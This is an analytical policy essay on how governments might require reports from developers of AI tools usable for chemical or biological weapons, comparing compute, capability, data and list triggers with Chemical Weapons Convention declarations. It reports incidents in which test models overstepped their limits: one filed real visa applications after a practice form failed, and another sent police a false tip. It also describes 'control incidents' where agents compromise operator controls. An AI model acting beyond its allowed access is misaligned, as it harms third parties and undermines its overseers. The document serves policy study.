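Storing the companies' answers is a more serious concern. They would have described how the most advanced companies protected their model weights and which dangerous tasks their models could perform. The bureau itself called this information "extremely sensitive", and a thief could have found all of it in one place. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it harms national defence, but that ban would not stop a hacker or prevent an accident like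 the journal's early release of the MegaSyn article.

Training runs were growing, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies each year. The bureau suggested that updates might keep the number down, and it had already proposed raising the networking speed at which a cluster would be covered, from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. But gains in efficiency are a reason to lower thresholds, because developers can reach the same capabilities with less computing power. If an agency raises them to spare companies paperwork, it may no longer receive reports on capabilities that once seemed to justify reporting.

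Verification was also weak. The act allows inspections, but the proposed rule provided only for questions and corrected answers. Officials could notice that a form was incomplete, but to detect false answers they would have needed the cluster reports, intelligence from another agency or an employee willing to talk.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. A further order, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), directed the president's advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order, including the Commerce proposal. Commerce had not finalized the proposal, and the quarterly reports never began.

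The duty ended quickly because one president had created it by executive order, which the next could revoke with another. The power to demand reports comes from the Defense Production Act, which an executive order cannot repeal, and a later president could use that power again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. But companies have little reason to build record-keeping systems for a duty that may disappear after the next election.

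### What Washington asks of developers in late 2026

After the revocation, federal policy relied mostly on voluntary agreements. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 moved policy partway back toward the revoked rule. It asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified testing process determines which systems are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities.

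This replaces a count of operations with a test of what a model can do, which is an improvement if the tests are good. But the capability tested is hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing toxins and remain outside the category if it were mediocre at breaking into computers. Small developers also face a new difficulty, because they cannot check their models against a secret benchmark.

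On paper the scheme is voluntary. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or advance clearance, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, which also warns that companies may feel unable to refuse. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered. The administration has also gone beyond requests by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

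Incident reports came next. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had accidentally filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one after the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

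The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four senior officials, responded by telling AI companies to report such behaviour and remedy it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It called this a national security obligation. Its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force then held its first formal meeting without discussing any new laws or rules. It gave Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, the job of building a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems.

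The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also cover near-misses and ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and look for the root cause.

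These definitions work well for the visa applications but poorly for drug discovery. MegaSyn produced its list of poisons on its operators' instructions, so the list would not count as a control incident. A user extracting a recipe from a chatbot would not count either, because the practices exclude events caused mainly by someone directing the model to misbehave. Michael's system should cover such jailbreaks. A stranger's request for help with a chemical weapon, like those Ekins received, involves no malfunction or breach and does not clearly fit either scheme.

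Any incident reporting rule also needs to specify when the reporting period starts. In July 2026, a model in testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic might have met a deadline of one week from discovery, but it would have missed a deadline of one week from the event by two months. The first of the visa applications dates from May, five months before the State Department heard about it.

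Companies have another reason to hesitate. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, because it shows what failed and when the engineers knew. One answer is to limit the liability of companies that report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, says that in November the task force advised agencies to do this for 12 months. That is a single, rather weak source, and even if it is right, advice to agencies would not stop a private lawsuit.

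The latest commitments are voluntary and concern how companies supervise themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September, and in December they agreed to dates for implementing it. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of independent board members should, if possible, meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor could provide the independent check that the 2024 proposal lacked, but only if the government also sees the findings.

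Biology and chemistry may get more attention soon. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, and one of its three subjects is biosecurity and dual-use applications. Congress has also begun to consider binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator for advanced AI inside the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A statute would be harder to undo than the 2023 order, but all three bills are about frontier models, so a drug company with a small toxicity predictor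 would probably still have nothing to report.

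## Defining the tools of concern by capability, data or list

A rule that covers small toxicity predictors needs a trigger other than the size of the training run. The computing power used in training is a fairly good guide to what a chatbot can do, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats it as an open question whether the same holds for specialised biological tools. Researchers have also tried to define the tools of concern by what they can do, by their training data, or by rating individual tools and listing those of greatest concern. Developers must know that a duty applies to them before they can comply, so it matters who can apply each definition and how early.

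### Capability: a definition taken from risky research

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the oversight of biological experiments. Biologists and officials have spent decades identifying the few experiments that could endanger the public through accident or misuse, and US research policy groups these experiments into categories. The paper matches each category with examples of AI capabilities. An experiment that makes a pandemic virus more transmissible calls for review, for instance, so a model that can predict or generate more transmissible variants has a "dual-use capability of concern".

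They preferred definitions based on capabilities to lists of named pathogens. They accepted that a list makes clear what is covered and helps to control access to the organisms themselves. But biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous design may not belong to any listed species. Officials who rely on a list may also stop looking for threats that are not on it.

One proposal is to test first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread between people can also harm large groups, but that harm is self-limiting. This order is sensible for biology, but it gives chemistry low priority. MegaSyn's ability to design more toxic molecules would count as a capability of concern, yet an authority with few staff might never test such software. A rule for drug discovery would therefore need its own chemical threshold.

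Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities they describe are generic and that someone still has to turn them into tests. Chatbots are usually tested with exam questions, but a model that reads only DNA cannot answer them. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2, a large model trained on genomes, reused an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins. The surest way to test a design is to make it in a laboratory, but making a dangerous one could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which use harmless tasks to gauge how well a model would do on dangerous ones.

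Only someone with a working model can run a capability test, so a capability can trigger a report after training and before release, but rarely sooner. A large company can run these tests, but a university group may not know how. When the paper appeared, no outside body had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had pledged to test their models before release, but the pledge did not define which capabilities were dangerous.

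An authority could define the tools of concern. Under the plan that Pannu put to Congress, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would review its definition at least every six months. Frequent revision would keep the definition current, but a developer's project could become subject to the rule partway through.

A capability definition also covers much legitimate work. Reviewers of a laboratory experiment can ask what the scientist wants to achieve, but a model such as the gene-therapy designer mentioned earlier may serve many aims. Pannu gives another reason why intention is a poor guide. US biosafety guidelines assume that a researcher chooses which genetic changes to make, but a generative model may propose changes that nobody chose.

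*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), published by the US research institute RAND, proposes an "if-then" framework in which a policy response follows if a tool crosses a threshold for a hazardous capability. The framework also includes steps that officials can take in advance. The paper argues that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond to a new hazard in anything close to real time.

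A rule could require a developer to report within two weeks if its model can design working toxins above a set success rate, and to keep the model's weights private until an authority has reviewed them. Below that rate, the developer would file only a short annual declaration. Such a rule would settle in advance what happens after a report, which the 2024 Commerce proposal left open. But a developer that never tests its model won't know whether it has crossed the threshold and will have nothing to report, and one that fears the response has a reason not to test. An if-then rule therefore needs either compulsory tests or outside testers.

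### The export control on "intrusion software"

Experience in cyber security shows the risk of defining software by its function. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control agreement described earlier, added controls related to "intrusion software". They worried that companies were selling spying tools to governments, some of which used them against journalists and dissidents.

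The definition of intrusion software covered software that was specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracted or altered data or changed how a program runs so that it would carry out outside instructions. The members controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a person with an infected computer might export it by accident.

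Defensive researchers objected that this described their own work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it, and such a program can meet the definition. Explaining how it works to a software company abroad could then count as exporting controlled technology. Firms that test their clients' security by attacking it also use much the same tools as criminals. The conflict peaked in May 2015, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which later drafted the AI reporting rule, proposed to put the controls into American law. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences. Users would also have remained exposed while a researcher waited for a licence to report a flaw.

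The bureau received more than 260 comments, dropped its draft and went back to the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded certain tools for updating software. The United States brought in the controls in 2022, with a licence exception for most legitimate exports.

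The exemptions for disclosure and incident response depend on why people share the technology and with whom. A better technical description of an exploit would not have separated attackers from defenders, because both write the same code. Toxicity models pose the same difficulty. A definition that covers any model able to predict lethal doses would include most companies that screen their drugs for safety. An exemption for patient safety would exclude those companies, but also any company whose ordinary program can be repurposed for harm in an afternoon. The narrower exemption for disclosure is a more useful template. Applied to chemistry, it would have let Ekins take his results to Spiez Laboratory without first asking for permission.

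The comparison has limits, since an export licensing requirement can stop or delay work and a reporting duty need not. An overbroad reporting duty would mainly waste the time of developers and the officials who read their forms.

### Data: objective rules for new pathogen research

The trigger could also be based on a model's training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's abilities depend closely on this data. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2 did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Some of the Bloomfield team then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and its predictions about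 them improved.

They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, with stricter controls at each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
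| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, persist in the environment or escape detection | Only for users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, severe or resistant to immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening before access |

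Bloomfield and colleagues propose rules for newly created data that are meant to leave little room for personal judgement. The rules would specify the family of pathogens, the characteristics that an experiment measures and the quantity of data it collects, all of which a scientist can look up without predicting anything. US policy on dual-use research, by contrast, depends on whether scientists "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would produce a more infectious pathogen. Careful scientists can disagree about that, and the answer depends on their having thought about misuse, which Ekins had not.

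Their own draft is not yet objective. Its definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" something, so the test still contains the phrase they criticise. They treat the draft as a starting point and would have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the objective version. The board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, and its rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

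The head of a research project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. These proposals come from experience with genetic privacy, where committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to grant access to data and applicants have little chance of appeal.

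A data classification would apply much earlier than a capability test, because it would exist before anyone trained a model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls on access to data but no separate report from AI developers, though their labels could easily trigger one. A company that trained a model on BDL-3 data would know it had done so, whatever the size of the model. The label would also cover someone who adapts an existing model with a small amount of hazardous data, a case that the compute thresholds mostly missed.

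For the most sensitive data, the authors favour trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where researchers bring their code and the data stay inside. The operator checks what leaves and keeps a log. An authority could use the log to see who had trained what, without relying on the developer's account. However, this approach has serious drawbacks. The systems would need enough computing power to train AI, and a model trained on high-hazard data could not leave in its raw form. A vaccine company might not want to keep its most valuable model on somebody else's computers.

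The restrictions would burden vaccine and antiviral developers most, because they need data on how viruses evade immunity and resist drugs. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

The scheme's larger omissions begin with existing data, which would stay as they are, including whatever is already public. Some models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and the paper concedes that the scheme would need revision if models could generalise that well from lower-level data. The scheme also omits chemical data, so the toxicity measurements behind a program like MegaSyn would fall under BDL-0, together with almost everything else. A chemical version would be hard to keep narrow because drug developers routinely collect such measurements.

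### Rated lists: the Global Risk Index

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they built it. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design, the prediction of pathogens' properties and automated experiments. They found 1,131 tools (an earlier count, mentioned above, was 1,107) and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They gave each of these a single score based on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

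RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, for which it recommended action, and 15 Amber, for which it recommended case-by-case review. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open-source. The researchers selected the 57 tools for being advanced, so these proportions do not describe biological AI as a whole.

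One of the categories is the design of small biomolecules, so the index comes closer to ordinary drug discovery than a definition built around pandemics does. The raters also didn't need to wait for developers to recognise a danger in their own work, because outside experts can rate a tool from its published description. A developer only has to check whether the tool is on the list.

At present, however, developers cannot check whether their tools are among the finalists, because the index does not name them, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. There is reason for discretion, since a public ranking of dangerous tools would also help someone looking for one. But a company cannot comply with a secret list, so an authority that used one would have to write to the affected developers privately.

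A list also lags behind the tools, because its compilers can usually rate a tool only once someone has described it. By then an open tool may be on thousands of computers, and, as Zakaria notes, nobody can recall it. The list also needs constant updating, since most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Compilers can easily miss private tools, and even if the list were complete, they would rate each tool as its developer describes it. A rating of MegaSyn, for example, might not have allowed for a change in its scoring.

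RAND is building a successor that would run continuously. A language model would read technical descriptions of new tools and pass the worrying ones to experts. The public would get summaries, and trusted governments would get fuller assessments. Developers would also get a calculator that estimates risk from a model's characteristics and their plans for releasing it. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate. The calculator could still be more useful for a reporting duty than the continuous monitoring, because developers could use it before release and an authority could ask the same factual questions on a form.

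### When a language model operates the tools

All these definitions become harder to apply when a general language model runs the specialist tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested how well 15 language models can do this. Each model had to plan a protein-design project concerning a virus that infects humans, then complete eight separate tasks, such as finding data, choosing software, running a protein-design program and judging the results. The researchers withheld the virus's identity, the properties involved and the scoring method from publication. Each model attempted each task ten times, and a perfect answer scored 1.

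Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task. The best two of the remaining models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared well with 11 human specialists, who did three of the tasks without AI and under time limits.

| Average score | Human specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design program | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
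| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight tasks after planning. That is some way from doing the whole project reliably. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates to estimate how often it would complete every task:

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027

This is about one complete success in 37 attempts. The test was also easier than real work in some respects. The researchers had installed the software and gave the models the correct results of earlier steps when later tasks needed them, so mistakes did not carry forward. Nobody made any of the proteins. On the other hand, the models all date from 2025, and the newest ones are much better at long tasks.

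The open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, mostly did worse, partly because they stopped before finishing. When the researchers excluded the runs that stopped early, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.96 and 0.97 at running the design program, above the human average. These figures are rough because few runs remained, but they suggest that the weaker models lacked persistence more than skill, and persistence has improved quickly since.

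Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. They recommended further tests of what agents can design.

Classifying tools one by one would miss much of this. The protein programs in ABLE are standard research software, and the language models are general assistants. An official could reasonably classify each as low-risk and still overlook what a novice could do with them together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects such combinations to become a normal way of working within a few years.

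The Frontier Model Forum describes two further problems. Agents may become able to reproduce some functions of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, and non-experts may use agents to build new tools for a single narrow job. A list cannot include these new tools in advance, though data controls might still help if building them required restricted data. The forum thinks safeguards inside each tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may not respect them. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, cites a finding that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

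One remedy is to define the danger for whole systems. The Belfer Center has proposed federal rules for advanced models and autonomous laboratories that, alone or in combination, exceed set thresholds for computing and biological capability. Testing every combination is impractical. The 1,131 tools in the index and the 15 language models in ABLE would make 16,965 pairs, and an agent can use several tools in a row. It would be more practical to ask the organisation that runs an agent which tools it has connected, and to require an update when it adds one with a capability of concern. A drug company could answer that question, as could someone running an open-weight agent at home, but the home user would have little reason to report it.

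### Is the evidence strong enough to regulate on?

Some researchers think all of this is premature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the fullest statement of that view among the works discussed here, describes a chain that runs from a person's intention to an idea, then to biological data such as a genome, and on to a living organism that someone must grow and test. AI that helps with one link does not necessarily make an attack more likely. The paper finds that existing studies are at an early stage, often speculative and weak in method, and it finds no immediate risk from the language models and biological tools available at the time. It calls for better theories of how AI could lead to physical harm, and properly controlled experiments under realistic conditions, before governments make particular assessments compulsory.

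Later work supports part of this. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, likewise stresses that the danger depends on who is using which tool. Pannu and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that only one of their example capabilities, designing viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. In August 2026 a RAND report's lead author told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but warned that capabilities were advancing very fast (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

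The evidence has improved since 2024. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls two studies from February 2026 the most rigorous attempts so far to measure the risk empirically. One is the randomised laboratory trial described earlier, in which language models gave novices no significant advantage. ABLE shows real ability in computer-based work but did not test laboratory work. Together, the trial and ABLE support concern about design and planning more than about production, at least for the models of 2025.

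Supporters of if-then rules answer that a threshold can be set before anyone knows how large the risk is. Participants at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended specific, measurable indicators so that officials could act in time even where a full estimate of the risk was impractical. If no model crosses the threshold, the strict response never applies. Pannu and colleagues add that a test showing that most biological models are harmless would be extremely informative and would spare those models unnecessary rules.

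Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has been published. But if the law requires a test that measures the wrong thing, developers will pass it and officials will be falsely reassured. An unreliable test is a weak basis for blocking a model, or even for deciding who must report.

This objection applies less to factual questions like those suggested earlier, because a company can answer them without judging how likely an attack is. The answers would also give researchers some of the evidence the critics found missing, provided the authority could share them without publishing a guide to the most dangerous tools.

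## Declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies have answered factual questions of this kind since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but it also covers ordinary factories, including some that make medicines, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. A company reports which chemicals it makes and in what amounts, without having to judge whether its work is dangerous, and inspectors may come to check.

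### From the company to The Hague

The convention binds states, so a company reports to its own government, which reports to the OPCW. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows how this works in Britain.

1. About 350 companies, universities and other organisations a year give information about their chemicals to the national authority, an office inside the department. They use a secure online database.
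2. The authority turns this into national declarations and sends them to the OPCW over a secure link.
3. The OPCW's permanent staff in The Hague, the Technical Secretariat, assess the declarations and select sites to inspect.
4. The inspectors visit. British law obliges the site to let them in.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security carries out the national authority's work. The same bureau proposed quarterly reports on AI. Like the convention's declarations, those reports would cover companies' plans as well as their past activity.

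The OPCW depends on national laws that require companies to provide information, but many governments have only partial legislation. Of 24 states taking part in talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 have comprehensive legislation, five have partial legislation and five have none, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Two of the five states with no legislation have not joined the convention.

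### The schedules, and the plants outside them

An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful purpose and that states developed or used mainly as weapons. It includes VX and the poison ricin. Schedule 2 chemicals could go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals could also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk for ordinary purposes.

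Controls are tightest on Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. In Britain, almost anyone who wants to make, possess or use them needs a licence. Eleven organisations received licences in 2025 for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and two of them were licensed to produce the chemicals as well as use them.

Most medicines are on none of the lists. The convention reaches their manufacturers through a further category, discrete organic chemicals, which covers every compound of carbon except its oxides and sulphides and metal carbonates. The OPCW monitors these plants because their equipment may be capable of making materials for chemical weapons, whatever they make today. Like the rules that researchers have proposed for biological AI, this rule is based on capability, but its drafters found annual production in tonnes, a crude measure that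 any plant manager can apply.

The inspection thresholds in the table come from NACWC, India's national authority, which explains that they are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are calculated from that rule. Precursors are ingredients for making other chemicals.

| Category | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
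| Schedule 2, one specially marked toxic chemical | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | A lower amount than for inspection | 200 tonnes a year |
| Discrete organic chemicals, all together | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| A single discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

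A plant may therefore have to declare without being subject to routine inspection. For example, a plant whose only product is 40 tonnes a year of a medicine containing fluorine must declare, but it produces too little for a routine inspection.

Below the thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3, governments report national totals. Britain sets no minimum for contributing to these totals, so an organisation that imports even a tiny amount of a Schedule 2 chemical has to tell the authority. In 2025, 253 organisations supplied such figures, and the authority gives the OPCW only the totals. In the same year, 66 British organisations declared discrete organic chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 chemicals, one declared Schedule 1 chemicals and none declared Schedule 3 chemicals. The government therefore receives information from several times as many organisations as the OPCW does, with little loss of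 privacy for those organisations.

### The yearly timetable

States declare their plans in the autumn and their past activities in the spring. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the status of past-activity declarations as of 31 March 2026. Some states file a "nil" declaration to confirm that they have nothing to report.

| What states declare | Deadline | States that had filed | Of these, late |
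|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 24 | 3 |
| Plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites in 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 37, plus 4 nil | 2 |
| Activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 90, plus 11 nil | 21 of the 90 |
| Activities in 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 66, plus 6 nil | None yet |

Nearly a quarter of the states with something to declare for 2024 missed the deadline. Belgium was a day late, while Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. For 2025, three fewer such states filed on time than for 2024. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, has asked governments that expect to be late to explain why in advance, and three did so in 2026.

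For discrete organic chemicals, states update a list of plants each spring and do not forecast the year ahead, so the OPCW might first hear in March 2026 about a plant that opened in January 2025. That delay matters little for a factory, which takes years to build and stays where it is, but would matter a good deal for an AI model that a company can train in a fortnight.

### What inspectors check

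*Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a guide for American companies from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists four aims for inspectors: to confirm that the declaration is accurate, to confirm that the plant's activity is commercial, to look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and to look for signs that someone has diverted scheduled chemicals to another use. Plant staff write and present a briefing at the start of the visit. Inspectors can take samples for laboratory analysis, as they did at one British plant in 2025. None of the four aims requires inspectors to look at the software a company uses to design its molecules.

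The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 facilities. The other 130, or 65%, were at plants that make unscheduled chemicals, a broad category that includes drug factories.

The Secretariat plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. By early March it had completed 45 of the 2026 inspections, roughly on pace, but the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from finishing the rest. Some states also pay their contributions late, and in 2025 the OPCW had to take 3 million euros from its reserves to cover the shortfall.

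Routine inspections check what a state has declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at short notice to look for anything it has not declared. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

Syria shows how much a declaration can omit. It joined the convention in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon that Syria had declared. But inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and the OPCW has since concluded that the former government tried to mislead it. In March 2026, 19 of 26 questions remained open.

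Physical evidence can also disappear. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders. Officials of Syria's new government told them that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found pieces at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders. Someone who deletes an AI model, or moves it to another computer, may leave no such remains.

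### How the OPCW protects trade secrets

A drug factory's declaration and the inspectors' notes could interest a competitor, so the convention has a Confidentiality Annex, and the OPCW has a detailed policy based on it. The OPCW keeps confidential information on computers with no connection to outside networks. It may publish the total amount of Schedule 2 chemicals traded in a year, but not how much of each chemical an individual country makes.

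The precautions are necessary. Between the Council's meetings of October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious e-mails and at least one advanced malware campaign that could have given attackers access to its confidential files.

Chemical companies have been subject to the Convention's declarations and inspections for almost three decades, which is some evidence that outsiders can check a business without ruining it. Confidential information would be harder to protect in inspections of AI models. A chemist can test a sample for a nerve agent without learning how to run the factory, but finding out what a chemical design model can do requires running it, and its proposals are what the company hopes to patent.

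### Toxic chemicals that no list names

Lists of chemicals and tonnages determine who has to declare, but the ban itself is much wider. Under the general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends it to kill or harm people through its toxic effects, whether or not a schedule lists it. The same criterion protects legitimate work, so a laboratory may hold a small amount of a nerve agent to test an antidote.

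In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a substance that drug researchers know well. They based this on analyses of samples from his body. Russia sent its own diplomatic notes, which the OPCW circulated to all members.

Epibatidine comes from a South and Central American frog and is not in any of the schedules. The Director-General replied to the five governments that it did not matter whether the poison was scheduled or whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. The convention covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity.

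He also said that laboratories had made epibatidine since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers. They gave up because it was too toxic, more so than VX, and because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. If the five governments are right, the poison used in the murder was an abandoned drug candidate. Every large drug company has an archive of compounds it dropped as too toxic, and developers use records of this kind to train AI models to predict toxicity.

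Under the general-purpose criterion, a new computer-designed molecule is not exempt from the ban just because the treaty's drafters did not know of it. But inspectors cannot check compliance with the criterion by counting, because it depends on intention, which a poisoner will not declare. To enforce it, a state needs police, intelligence or a tip.

### One firm, with a factory and without one

A hypothetical British company makes 250 tonnes a year of an ingredient for a common painkiller. The ingredient is a discrete organic chemical without phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and the factory uses no chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules.

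The company is above the 200-tonne threshold, so it reports its output to the national authority after the end of each year. The authority passes the information on by 31 March. From then on the OPCW may choose the factory for a visit. Between 2021 and 2025, inspectors made 16 visits to British plants of this kind, while an average of about 70 organisations declared each year. That is one visit a year for every 22 declarants. If the choice were random, the chance of at least one inspection in ten years would be

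1 − (21/22)^10 ≈ 0.37

or a little over a third. This is a rough figure, since the OPCW does not simply draw lots and some of the declarants are too small to inspect.

If sales fall and the factory makes only 150 tonnes, the company no longer has anything to declare. If its product contained fluorine, the company would still have to declare it, because 150 tonnes is above the 30-tonne limit for such chemicals, but the factory would make too little to be inspected.

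If the company sells the factory and keeps an office with a dozen chemists and a chemical design model, the office has nothing to declare because it produces no chemicals. The model proposes thousands of molecules a week, the chemists pick a few, and a contractor makes several grams of each. The contractor has to declare only if its own output passes a threshold, and grams of experimental compounds are too little to push it past one. The office would still have nothing to declare if its chemists repeated the MegaSyn experiment.

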